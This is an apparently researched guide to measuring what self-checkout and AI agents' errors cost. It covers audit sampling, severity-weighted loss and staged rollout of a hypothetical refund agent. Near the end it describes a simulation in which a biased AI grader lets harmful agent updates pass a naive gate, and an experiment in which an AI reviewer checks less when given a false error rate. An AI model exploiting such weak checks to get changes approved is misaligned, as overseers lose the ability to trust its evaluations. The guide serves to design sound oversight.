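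Store losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after self-checkout was introduced. Losses were also 33% higher in stores with self-checkout than in those without, The Grocer reports. The 22% figure is probably the better estimate of the machines' effect, because it compares the same stores before and after, which excludes lasting differences between stores. The gap between stores may be larger because chains tended to install machines where losses were already high, or because losses keep growing after the first year as more customers use the machines.

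The 22% rise in Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026) equals 26 basis points and comes from 1,300 stores at eight grocers. Everseen sells software that detects unscanned items, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Even so, its figure is lower than the 41 basis points that Beck's rule predicts when 41% of sales go through self-checkout, although use was probably lower in the first year.

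The study also separates the losses by cause, which a stock count can't do. In every 10,000 self-checkout transactions, 100 to 480 include a missed scan. Each costs €2.50 on average, for a total of €250 to €1,200. In about 20, the customer chooses the wrong product on the screen, which costs the shop around €30 altogether.

Walkaways, in which a customer leaves without paying for anything, are much rarer but cost €88 on average, as much as 35 missed scans. In a typical case, the payment fails and the customer leaves with the goods anyway, according to Convenience Store. Most software that detects unscanned items isn't designed to catch walkaways, since the customer may have scanned everything.

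Retailers still can't tell how much of the loss is theft. Their estimates of how many missed scans are deliberate range from 6% to 80%. A camera can show that a customer didn't scan an item, but not whether the customer meant to. The Grocer opened its report by attributing the whole 22% rise to theft, while Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told the magazine that most self-checkout loss comes from ordinary people making everyday mistakes. The estimates vary too widely to establish either claim.

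Retailers show signs of managing the problem better. Convenience Store reports that total losses in the study's sample were no higher than in 2018. The Grocer reports that losses from self-checkout have probably grown as a share of store sales. Both can be true if other losses fell. Cosgrove (2026), in *The Shrink Story Is Changing*, writes that reducing shrink is becoming the whole business's job, not just the loss-prevention department's. In the survey Cosgrove cites, 85% of food retailers said they had been at least somewhat successful in meeting their goals for reducing shrink, though they had set those goals themselves.

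### Which fixes worked?

The simplest fix in the 2026 study is an on-screen message that asks the customer to check or re-scan an item. More than 80% of customers then correct the mistake. Some of them may have been stealing, since a thief who sees the message will probably scan the item too, but the shop doesn't need to know which customers are thieves for the message to work.

One retailer installed exit gates, and walkaways fell by 28%. Store losses fell by 30 to 40 basis points over 12 months, which is more than self-checkout adds to losses in an average store's first year. The gates may also have stopped shoplifters who never went near a checkout, or the retailer may have put them in stores with unusually high losses. According to the University of Leicester, screens that show customers a video of themselves reduced losses by 12%, and software that detects missed scans reduced them by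 9%.

Losses also depend on staff. Everseen reports that better training for supervisors reduced shrink by 23 basis points and that they responded to alerts 30% faster. Everseen sells software, not training, so it had little reason to exaggerate this. In the 2018 study, ten companies said how many machines one supervisor could manage, and their answers clustered around five or six.

Weighing the bagged goods is an older method. In the 2022 survey, 71% of grocers used it, and retailers rated it the most effective control, though they based this on opinion, not tests. It annoys customers when the machine stops them unnecessarily, and three companies in the 2018 study had switched it off mainly for that reason. Another set its machines to ignore the first mismatch in each transaction, and found that customers were much happier and shrink didn't rise much.

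These results cannot be added together, because two fixes may prevent the same loss and some of the figures come from a single retailer. Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout's shrink problem persists, report says* (2026) notes that the study called for more rigorous measurement and better analysis of whether the investments pay off.

Still, the evidence favours fixing self-checkout over removing it in most stores, because removal also gives up the labour saving. For the supermarket with sales of $20 million, the average first-year rise in shrink of 26 basis points costs $52,000 a year, and Beck's 50 basis points would cost $100,000. Both are well below the vendor-sponsored estimate of $184,000 saved on labour. But that estimate includes employees who moved to other jobs, and the machines cost money too. If the real saving is only half that, $92,000, the store still gains at 26 basis points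 but loses $8,000 a year at 50. At 50 basis points, supervisor training that reduced shrink by 23 basis points would save $46,000 a year, and self-checkout would be profitable again if the training cost less than $38,000.

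## Which measurements show what an AI agent's failures cost?

An organisation learns most about an AI agent's failures by fully checking a random sample of the agent's cases and a random sample of cases that people handled. More common measures are the share of cases the agent handles alone, the number of complaints, the average handling time and the labour saved. All four can improve while the agent loses money, because complaints reflect only the failures that somebody reports and the other three reflect activity.

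### Why common measures flatter an agent

If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer who then gives up, no clerk sees the claim, so it counts as handled by the agent alone. An agent can also raise the share of cases it handles alone by making it harder to reach a person. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* describes an agent that helps people with overdue loans. Its developers raised its customer-satisfaction score by 40 points, while the share of cases it handled alone improved only slightly. The score was still 23.6 points below that of expert human staff. Measuring only the share of cases handled alone would have missed this gap.

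Complaints are no better, because a customer who receives a refund by mistake has no reason to complain, and one who is wrongly refused €20 may not bother. Few customers give ratings either. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers rated only 17% of 680,676 service chats in an August 2024 experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao.

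Judging the AI agent by handling time would have misled Alibaba in that experiment. The company randomly split 647 customer service workers into two groups. One answered every chat, while the other supervised the agent on standard problems and answered the rest. The agent made chats shorter on average and barely changed how often customers came back, but ratings for the standard problems fell substantially. A current agent might be rated higher than one from 2024, but chat length would still be a poor guide to ratings.

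Work can also go faster because people check less of it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft. One corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other skims the draft and takes six. An earlier experiment that Lijo reanalyses found a similar pattern among consultants, on a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Those who used GPT-4 after an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI.

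Labour savings look too large when another department corrects an AI agent's mistakes. If the refund agent's errors go to a complaints team, the claims department can still report saving €36,000 a week.

### From an error rate to a cost

The error rate that an organisation observes depends on how many errors somebody notices:

observed error rate = e × d

Here e is the true error rate and d is the chance that somebody notices an error. If complaints reveal one error in ten, a true error rate of 10% looks like 1%. The full cost of a claim is

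cost per claim = r + e × c + v

where r is the running cost, c the average cost of an error that reaches a customer, and v the average cost of review and rework. For the refund firm, with no review and €60 per error, this gives:

| | Agent, judged by complaints | Agent, true cost | Clerks, true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost or labour | €0.40 | €0.40 | €4.00 |
| Errors | 1% × €60 = €0.60 | 10% × €60 = €6.00 | 2% × €60 = €1.20 |
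| Cost per claim | €1.00 | €6.40 | €5.20 |

The firm thinks it is saving €4.20 per claim, but it is losing €1.20 per claim, or €12,000 a week if the agent settles every claim. The agent breaks even at an error rate of 8%, because €0.40 + 8% × €60 = €5.20.

Judging the clerks by complaints as well doesn't solve the problem. If customers report one in ten of the clerks' errors, the clerks appear to cost €4.12, and the agent still looks €3.12 cheaper. The apparent gap in error rates shrinks from 8 percentage points to 0.8, although the agent's rate still looks five times as high as the clerks'.

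A firm that doesn't know what an error costs can calculate how much an error would have to cost to cancel out the tool's savings. Lijo does this by dividing the saving per case by the number of extra errors per case. The refund agent saves €3.60 in labour per claim and makes 8 more errors per 100 claims, so it breaks even when an error costs €3.60 ÷ 0.08 = €45. Managers may be able to judge whether a typical error costs more than €45 even if they can't give an exact figure. For the consultants, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 47 minutes of work per wrong answer.

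Review can make an inaccurate agent worthwhile. Suppose a clerk reviews each of the agent's decisions in a quarter of the usual time, which costs €1, and catches half the errors. Settling those claims again costs €4 each, or €0.20 averaged over all claims. The total is then

€0.40 + (5% × €60) + (€1.00 + €0.20) = €4.60

This is less than the clerks' €5.20, although 5% of customers now get the wrong result instead of 2%. The firm must not count the same rework in both c and v. Lijo withdrew an earlier benchmark partly because it added a charge for rework that the recorded times already included.

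Understating an agent's error rate can also make reviewers less careful. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs drafted by another AI, with errors planted in 30% of them. When the reviewer knew the true rate, no errors got through. When it was told 3%, it made no checks on 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference.

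The experiment tested one AI model, which was told what checks and errors cost, so it isn't direct evidence about people. But if the refund firm tells its reviewers that the agent is wrong 1% of the time, they have good reason to check less. They will then notice fewer errors, and the observed error rate will fall further.

### How many claims should the firm audit?

The firm needs random full audits, because partial checks can miss most errors, as they did at self-checkout. Lijo recommends that auditors review only finished cases, including those the AI didn't handle, without knowing which ones it did.

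The uncertainty in the result depends mainly on the number of claims audited. At 95% confidence, the margin on either side is roughly

1.96 × √(e × (1 − e) ÷ n)

where n is the number of audits. If the firm audits 200 claims and finds 20 errors, the margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 14%. That range includes the 8% break-even point, so the firm still can't tell whether the agent is losing money. If it audits 1,000 claims and finds 100 errors, the margin is about 2 points and the range is 8.1% to 11.9%, just above break-even.

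Even if the true error rate is 10%, however, an audit of 1,000 claims has about a 40% chance of finding too few errors to rule out 8%. To have a 90% chance of ruling it out, the firm needs to audit about 2,100 claims. The break-even point is also uncertain, because it depends on the clerks' error rate, which the firm has to measure in the same way.

An audit costs much less than a bad decision. If a full audit takes twice as long as settling a claim, it costs €8, so 1,000 audits cost €8,000. An agent with a 10% error rate loses €12,000 in a week at full volume.

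As a rule of thumb, if k audits find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ k, so a rate of about 1% is still possible after 300 clean audits. That rate would be acceptable for errors that cost €60. But if some errors cost €5,000, one in about every 1,000 claims is enough to cancel the agent's advantage over the clerks. Ruling out that rate takes more than 3,000 clean audits.

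An audit also gives the firm an estimate of d. If the audit finds errors in 10% of claims and 1% of claims draw complaints, people notice about one error in ten. The firm can then use complaints as a warning between audits, provided it re-estimates d when the agent changes. A new version that writes more persuasive refusals, for instance, might get fewer complaints without making fewer mistakes.

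Auditors make mistakes too, so a second clerk should look at any claim where the auditor disagrees with the original decision. An AI grader would be cheaper, but the firm would need people to check a sample of the claims it passes as well as those it fails.

Audits can also favour an agent. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that experts assessed 747 customer-support interactions and found at least one error in 25.9% of those in the control group and 9.3% of those handled by the AI agent. After the agent went live, average customer satisfaction stayed between 4.08 and 4.10 for about five weeks. The company couldn't have known from that score alone whether the error rate was 9% or 26%.

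### How an average can mislead

Agents are much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

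An average over such different tasks changes whenever the mix of tasks changes. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. But the company cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the increase may overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

The refund firm could make a poor decision by looking only at the average. Suppose 80% of its claims are simple and 20% are complex, and that both kinds take clerks the same time:

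| | Agent's error rate | Agent's cost per claim | Clerks' error rate | Clerks' cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 4% | €2.80 | 1% | €4.60 |
| Complex claims | 34% | €20.80 | 6% | €7.60 |
| All claims | 10% | €6.40 | 2% | €5.20 |

On average the agent is too expensive, but on simple claims it saves €1.80 per claim, or €14,400 a week. The saving is smaller if simple claims take clerks less time than complex ones, as they probably do. A random sample of 1,000 claims would include only about 200 complex ones, so the firm should audit more complex claims and weight the results to match the actual mix of claims.

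Even within one type of task, a single success doesn't show that an agent is reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, they succeeded on an average of only 86% of the groups.

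These figures don't predict error rates in office work, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Four people tried one question from each group, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. That figure excludes questions the researchers dropped because fewer than three of the four people solved them. The researchers didn't test whether the same person would be right every time.

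On average, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. An audit that ran each refund claim through the agent twice would therefore expose inconsistency, but not an error that the agent always makes. Testing one example of each type of claim isn't enough either, because when one of the top 12 models failed any question in a group of four, it usually failed only one.

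About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. If the refund agent handles photographs of damaged goods, the firm should measure its error rate on those claims separately. The firm should also repeat the audit if it changes the agent's settings to save money. When Kelly and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason less before answering, the share of groups it answered with complete consistency fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. The model could still answer almost every group correctly at least once, so a short demonstration might not have revealed the difference.

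Averages can also hide a few very expensive errors. The experts who assessed the support agent with a 9.3% error rate found critical errors in only 0.7% of the interactions they checked for such errors. To account for differences in severity, a firm can calculate a *severity-weighted loss* by multiplying the rate of each kind of error by its cost and adding the results.

Suppose the refund agent makes a €20 error on 9% of claims and a €420 error on 1%. The average error costs €60, as before, and errors cost €6.00 per claim. A new version halves the rate of small errors but doubles the rate of large ones. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 6.5%, which is below the old break-even point, but the cost of errors rises to €9.30 per claim. If the firm looked only at the error rate, it would expand the agent's rollout even though its errors had become more expensive overall.

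### Who does the rework?

AI can save time for one person while creating work for another. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced a target for each engineer to use AI to double the number of code changes they got approved and merged into the company's software each month. The company did not reach the target until the tenth month.

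By then the number of changes had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that received a substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, but the count of merged changes showed neither this drop nor the heavier workload.

The share of the company's changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their data don't include defects or incidents. The reversal rate also leaves out faulty changes that nobody notices.

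Even a little rework can cause long delays if the people who do it are already busy. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that average time savings overstate the benefit of AI when reviewers miss errors that create work later. In a simple queueing model, raising a reviewer's workload from 90% to 95% of capacity more than doubles the average wait. A refund firm with only a few clerks to correct mistakes could build up a backlog even though the corrections look like a small share of its total work.

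Most estimates of rework come from surveys, and they agree poorly. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reports that 85% of employees in a survey by the software company Workday saved one to seven hours a week with AI. Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review and revise* reports that they lost 37% of that time to rework. That implies at most about 2.6 hours of rework a week, for someone who saves seven hours, which still leaves a clear net gain.

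ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* reports that the automation company Zapier surveyed more than 1,100 people who use AI at work and found that they spend four and a half hours a week on rework. Yet 92% of them said AI made them more productive. They may well be right, since the rework figure doesn't account for the hours AI saved them.

Measurements of rework can overstate the harm from AI if they don't subtract the time people would have spent without it. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp surveyed 1,150 US employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but is of little use. Fortune (2025) reported that 40% had received some in the past month and spent just under two hours dealing with each piece. But a BetterUp researcher quoted in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* said they would have spent only about 20 minutes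 less if the sender hadn't used AI. On that estimate, AI added about a sixth of the time spent on each piece, although it may also have increased the number of pieces.

People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced software developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, according to Lijo. Screen recordings gave a more direct measure of rework. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that, on 44 tasks, developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

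Some rework came later, when a reviewer sent the code back. Lijo calculates that developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on these fixes when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, though the difference may be due to chance. The tools date from early 2025, so today's figures are probably different, but a firm can use the same methods on its own work.

### Which measures are worth keeping?

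The refund firm could track eight measures, ranked by how much they would help it decide whether the agent is worth its cost. It can get the first four from one set of audits. The others are cheaper to collect continuously, and the firm can use them to spot problems between audits.

| Rank | Measure | What it misses | How staff or agents could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random full audit: share of randomly chosen claims that are wrong | Rare errors, and errors that auditors also make | Staff take more care with claims they know will be audited |
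| 2 | Difference from the comparison group: the agent's results minus the clerks' on similar claims | Changes that affect both groups | Managers send the agent the easier claims |
| 3 | Severity-weighted loss: rate of each kind of error times its cost | Harm that nobody has priced | Staff classify serious errors as minor |
| 4 | Results by case type: each measure split by kind of claim | Problems in types with few claims | Staff move failed claims into a category that doesn't count |
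| 5 | Repeat contacts: share of customers who return with the same problem within a set period | Customers who give up or were overpaid | The agent opens a new case for an old problem |
| 6 | Rework hours: time spent correcting the agent's work | Errors nobody finds | Staff record corrections as ordinary work |
| 7 | Work shifted: extra time spent by customers and other teams | Customers who leave | Managers leave the affected team out of the calculation |
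| 8 | Detection lag: time between an error and its discovery | Errors nobody has found yet | Staff count from the complaint instead of the payment |

Some of these distortions are easy to prevent. The firm can draw its audit sample only after the claims are settled, so that nobody can take special care with the ones to be audited. It can also assign similar claims to the agent and the clerks at random, which stops managers from giving the agent the easy ones.

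A repeat-contact rate means little without a comparison. In the Taobao experiment, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days, and people handled most of those chats. A manager who saw that rate for an AI agent, without one for people, might wrongly blame the agent.

A count of rework hours depends on staff knowing, and admitting, which work came from AI. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that 61% of 32,352 workers surveyed in 47 countries had avoided revealing that they used AI. This is less of a problem at the refund firm, because its payment system can record which claims the agent settled.

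Shifted work can have good effects as well as bad ones. The Taobao workers who supervised the AI agent gave more attention to the chats they still handled themselves, and Alibaba would have missed this improvement if it had looked only at the agent's chats. But if the refund agent asks every customer for three photographs that clerks never needed, customers do extra work that doesn't appear in the firm's accounts.

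Pay can also affect the results. Alibaba paid its workers a quality bonus for chats they handled themselves, but paid by volume for chats on the AI's standard problems. When the system handed over a customer who was already frustrated, workers sent fewer messages and looked less actively for a solution. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the late handover, but the pay scheme may also have contributed, because workers had less to gain from handling those chats well.

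Detection lag looks shortest just after launch. Four weeks after the refund agent starts work, every error found so far is at most four weeks old, even if most errors take months to surface. The firm can get a better estimate by auditing some claims that are already, say, 90 days old and counting how many of the errors a customer or clerk had reported by then. It could instead leave a few small errors from its audits uncorrected for 90 days to see how many are reported, but that is hard to justify to the customers concerned.

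## How is an AI agent introduced in stages?

An organisation can introduce an AI agent in six stages: replaying past cases, shadow mode, suggestions, a canary release on low-stakes cases, expansion alongside a comparison group, and full use with a fallback. During replay and shadow mode, the agent's output affects nobody. At the suggestion stage, a person approves each output before it reaches a customer. From the canary release onwards, the agent acts alone.

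Not every agent needs all six stages. Lonkar suggests a canary may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, while one that changes records or sets off other processes may need shadow mode or human approval instead. The refund agent sends money, so the firm uses every stage.

### How much can a faulty agent lose?

Multiplying the agent's share of the work by the weekly volume, its error rate, the cost per error and the detection lag gives the loss before anyone discovers a fault:

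loss = s × N × e × c × T

This is the earlier formula without the deduction for the clerks' own errors. If the refund agent gets 10% of claims wrong and nobody notices for eight weeks, the firm loses €24,000 at a 5% share (5% × 10,000 × 10% × €60 × 8) and €480,000 at full share.

| Detection lag | 5% of claims | 20% of claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | €3,000 | €12,000 | €60,000 |
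| 8 weeks | €24,000 | €96,000 | €480,000 |

The firm can limit the loss by giving the agent a smaller share of the claims or by finding errors sooner. If it finds errors within a week, it can give the agent 40% of the claims and risk the same €24,000 as it would by giving the agent 5% and taking eight weeks to find errors.

Clerks would have made a fifth as many errors on the same claims, so the agent causes an extra loss over eight weeks of €19,200 if it handles 5% of claims and €384,000 if it handles all of them. The formula assumes a steady error rate. If a new fault appears once the agent handles all the claims, only detecting it quickly can limit the loss.

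### Replay and shadow mode

In a replay, the firm runs the agent on old claims that clerks have already settled. Running it on 5,000 claims costs €2,000, and the firm can include rare cases, such as known frauds. But the clerks got about 2% of the old claims wrong, so when the agent disagrees with the record, somebody has to find out which is right. If the agent and the clerk made the same mistake, the comparison won't show it, so the firm should also check some of the claims on which they agree.

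An agent can treat the same claim differently on two runs, so *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends judging the agent on its results over many runs. The paper also recommends testing the whole process in a close copy of the live system and checking which records the agent changed, as well as its final answer. There is no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough, so the firm has to set its own.

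Shadow mode also tests the agent on today's claims, with their new products, changed rules, and late or incomplete data. In *Governed Capability Evolution*'s robot simulation, shadow runs revealed 40% of the upgrade faults that isolated tests had missed. The clerks shouldn't see the agent's decisions at this stage, because they might start to copy them, which would make the agent look more accurate than it is.

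Replay and shadow mode can't show what happens when the agent handles a claim differently from the clerk. If the agent asks for a photograph that the clerk never requested, no customer sends one, and the test can't continue realistically. These stages therefore test an agent's first decision better than its later ones.

### Suggestions that a person approves

Next, the agent proposes a settlement, and a clerk sends, changes or rejects it. The firm learns how staff use the agent and which suggestions they have to correct. Two large studies of older AI systems in customer support cover this kind of arrangement.

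*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a company that sells business software. The company's chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies that workers could edit or ignore. The company began in August 2020 with a randomised pilot of about 50 workers. On average, 5% of each team had access by October and 70% by January 2021. The budget and the supply of training determined the pace, since every worker needed a three-hour session and only two people taught the sessions.

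Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers, while the quality of the most skilled workers' chats fell slightly.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a randomised trial of a similar assistant at Alibaba, for chats about problems such as refunds and exchanges. For four weeks in January and February 2024, the company gave it to 2,895 of 5,940 support workers, all in their first year. Those with access identified customers' problems 7.9% faster and received slightly higher ratings. But their customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as other workers' customers did.

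A rising approval rate does not prove that an agent is ready to work alone. During the Alibaba trial, workers sent suggestions unedited in a growing share of chats, while the share in which they edited them first hardly changed. They may have learned that the suggestions were good, or they may have checked them less. At the software company, even the top workers followed more suggestions over time, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of these workers' chats.

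The gate should therefore depend on an audit of the approved claims. The auditors should grade both the agent's original suggestion and what the clerk sent, because the firm needs to know the agent's own error rate before it removes the clerk. The firm can also plant a few wrong suggestions to measure how many the clerks catch, as long as it intercepts the rest before they reach customers.

### From a canary to full use

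In the canary stage, the agent's own decisions reach customers for the first time. The firm can now see failed payments, customers who argue with the agent, and faults that appear only several steps into a claim. The firm starts with simple claims under €50 to keep both the number of errors and the cost of each one low. Good results on these claims are weak evidence that the agent can handle complex ones, so the firm should again start with a small share of claims whenever it gives the agent a new type.

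During expansion, the firm assigns claims to the agent or the clerks at random, because comparing the two can mislead when managers choose the groups. At the software company, workers who had the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by workers who never got it. But the workers who got the assistant had already been resolving 2.0 an hour without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues arrived at the 15% estimate after accounting for such differences.

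In Alibaba's randomized trial, using the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts among the fifth of workers with the best earlier ratings, a loss that the average did not show. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how these workers switched between simultaneous chats. Alibaba launched it for all agents the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group.

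The refund firm could avoid that by leaving 5% of claims with clerks even at full use. This is enough work for two clerks. If complaints then doubled, the firm could check whether they had also risen among the clerks' customers, as they might after a faulty batch of goods. Two clerks couldn't take back the whole workload, though, so the firm would still need a larger fallback.

A staged rollout should also include rehearsing the rollback. In the robot simulation, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of cases where an upgraded component began misbehaving after activation.

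The firm's written plan might look like this:

| Stage | Gate to the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | At most 100 of 5,000 past claims wrong | Nothing is live, so the firm repairs the agent and repeats the replay |
| Shadow mode | At most 20 of 1,000 current claims wrong | A serious kind of error that the replay did not reveal |
| Suggestions | At most 20 of 1,000 original suggestions wrong, and clerks catch 90% of planted errors | Approved claims contain more errors than clerks make alone |
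| Canary, 5% of claims | At most 20 of 1,000 settlements wrong, and eight weeks of customer follow-up | 20 or more errors among one week's 500 claims, or any payment above the agent's limit |
| Expansion, 20% and then 50% | Lower full cost per claim than the clerks for every type of claim the agent handles | Higher cost than the clerks on one type of claim, which returns to the clerks |
| Full use | No further gate, but regular audits continue | An audit above the limit, a new version or a new type of claim |

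The limit for going back is looser than the gate because the firm checks it every week. An agent as accurate as the clerks would reach the limit of 20 errors in 500 claims by chance only about once in 300 weeks, while one with a 10% error rate would almost certainly reach it in the first week.

An agent exactly as accurate as the clerks has only about a 56% chance of passing an audit that allows 20 errors in 1,000 claims. One with a 1% error rate almost always passes, and one with a 3% rate passes about 3% of the time. Failing the audit therefore doesn't prove that the agent is worse than the clerks, which is why Lonkar separates inconclusive results from rejections. The old process stays in place either way, but after an inconclusive result the firm may only need more data. It should decide before the first audit how much more it would collect.

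### Why does a small share produce evidence slowly?

At a 5% share, the agent settles 500 claims a week. Reliably distinguishing a 10% error rate from the 8% break-even point takes about 2,100 audits, as calculated earlier. If the firm audits one claim in ten, it needs 42 weeks to complete them. At full share, the same sampling rate would take just over two weeks, but an agent with a 10% error rate would make 1,000 errors a week.

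The firm can avoid most of this trade-off by auditing every claim in the canary. It then needs a little over four weeks. The audits cost €4,000 a week at €8 each, more than the €1,800 the agent saves on labour at that share. But they cut the detection lag to about a week, so a 10% error rate costs the firm around €3,000 before it can stop the agent.

### What do small trials miss?

Even a complete audit can't catch faults that don't occur during the trial. An eight-week canary of 4,000 claims has only about a 33% chance of including a fault that affects one claim in 10,000. A canary can also miss seasonal faults, since one run in spring includes no Christmas returns.

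The firm can guard against some rare disasters without waiting for one to happen. For example, it can program the payment system to refuse any payment above €500 that a clerk hasn't approved, whatever the agent decides. Lonkar recommends hard limits like this for catastrophic errors.

MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial, shows how large a study of rare failures has to be. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening or screening in which an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026). The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

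The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The trial required the rate with AI to be no more than 20% above the standard rate, even after allowing for chance.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a rate 12% lower. Allowing for chance, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed narrowly. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, at the same rate of false alarms. It reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

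Those rates amount to only about 175 interval cancers among nearly 106,000 women. At the same rates, a trial a tenth of the size would have had about 17. Its margin of error would have run from 66% lower to 125% higher, so it couldn't have ruled out that AI doubled the number of missed cancers.

The trial also had to last long enough for missed cancers to appear. The last women joined in December 2022, and the results came out in January 2026. The researchers looked for signs of harm sooner, in a planned interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result was reassuring evidence that detection hadn't fallen.

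At least one radiologist still read every image, so the trial is evidence for using one reader instead of two on most mammograms, not for removing radiologists entirely. A refund firm would need its own evidence to justify processing a type of claim without clerks.

Some harms at the refund firm appear slowly, such as orders lost when customers stop buying after an unfair refusal. An audit finds the refusal at once, but not the lost orders. To measure them, the firm has to follow the canary's customers for several months and compare their purchases with those of customers whose claims went to clerks.

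People also change their behaviour as they get used to an agent. Staff may check it less, as the approval figures from Alibaba might suggest, and customers may learn which false claims it accepts. When the agent handles only 5% of cases, a fraudster who knows a trick that works on it will usually get a clerk instead. More people have a reason to look for such tricks once the agent handles every case. Even a perfect audit of the canary would underestimate this fraud, so the firm should keep auditing closely after each expansion.

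### Why should an update send the agent back a stage?

An audit covers the version the firm tested. If the supplier replaces the underlying model or the firm rewrites the agent's instructions, the old results may no longer apply.

An AI system's results can change between versions, as they did with the mammography software. The Swedish trial used Transpara version 1.7. In a later comparison, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, while version 1.7 gave it to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the two versions were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The top score determined whether one or two radiologists read an image, so a hospital that used the trial's rules with version 2.1 would divide its radiologists' work differently. The newer system may well be better, but the trial didn't test it.

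Upgrades can also introduce new dangers while improving performance. In a robot simulation in *Governed Capability Evolution*, robots that took every upgrade immediately succeeded at 72.9% of tasks, compared with 67.4% when each upgrade had to pass staged checks first. But by the last of six rounds, 60% of the upgrades activated without checks were unsafe, compared with none of those activated after passing them.

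The checks can mislead. An AI grader might rate a new version of the refund agent higher only because its explanations are more convincing. In November 2026 Lonkar published a simulation of this problem. It had 3,000 runs, each with ten proposed updates. Each update was equally likely to be harmful or beneficial. A harmful update lowered performance by 0.10 on Lonkar's scale, and a beneficial one raised it by 0.25. To be acceptable, an update had to show a clear improvement of at least 0.05.

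When the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25, a harmful one looked like an improvement of 0.15. A naive rule that trusted the evaluator accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 runs. By chance, about three runs would contain no harmful updates (3,000 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 3), so the naive rule offered practically no protection. A gated rule, which first compared the evaluator with a trusted reference and corrected for the evaluator's bias, accepted no harmful updates in any run.

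The contrast depends on the numbers Lonkar chose. When the evaluator overrated updates by only 0.10, harmful ones looked neutral, and the naive rule rejected them too. In a separate test, the sample used to estimate the bias was unrepresentative, and the gated rule accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 runs. The refund firm could make the same mistake by checking its AI grader on simple claims and then using it on complex ones.

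The gated rule also accepted only 53% to 76% of the beneficial updates when each sample had 5,000 observations. It accepted all of them with 20,000, but few firms could audit on that scale for every update. The simulation shows that a biased evaluator can defeat a gate, but it involved no real agent, so it can't show how often this happens in practice.

The firm doesn't have to repeat every stage after every change. Lonkar recommends deciding in advance how much checking a change needs, based on its risk. If the firm changes only the wording of the agent's letters, a replay may be enough. A new model, or permission to make larger payments, should send the agent back to shadow mode and then to a canary. The agent also shouldn't rewrite its own instructions or memory during a canary, because the audits would then cover several versions of the agent.

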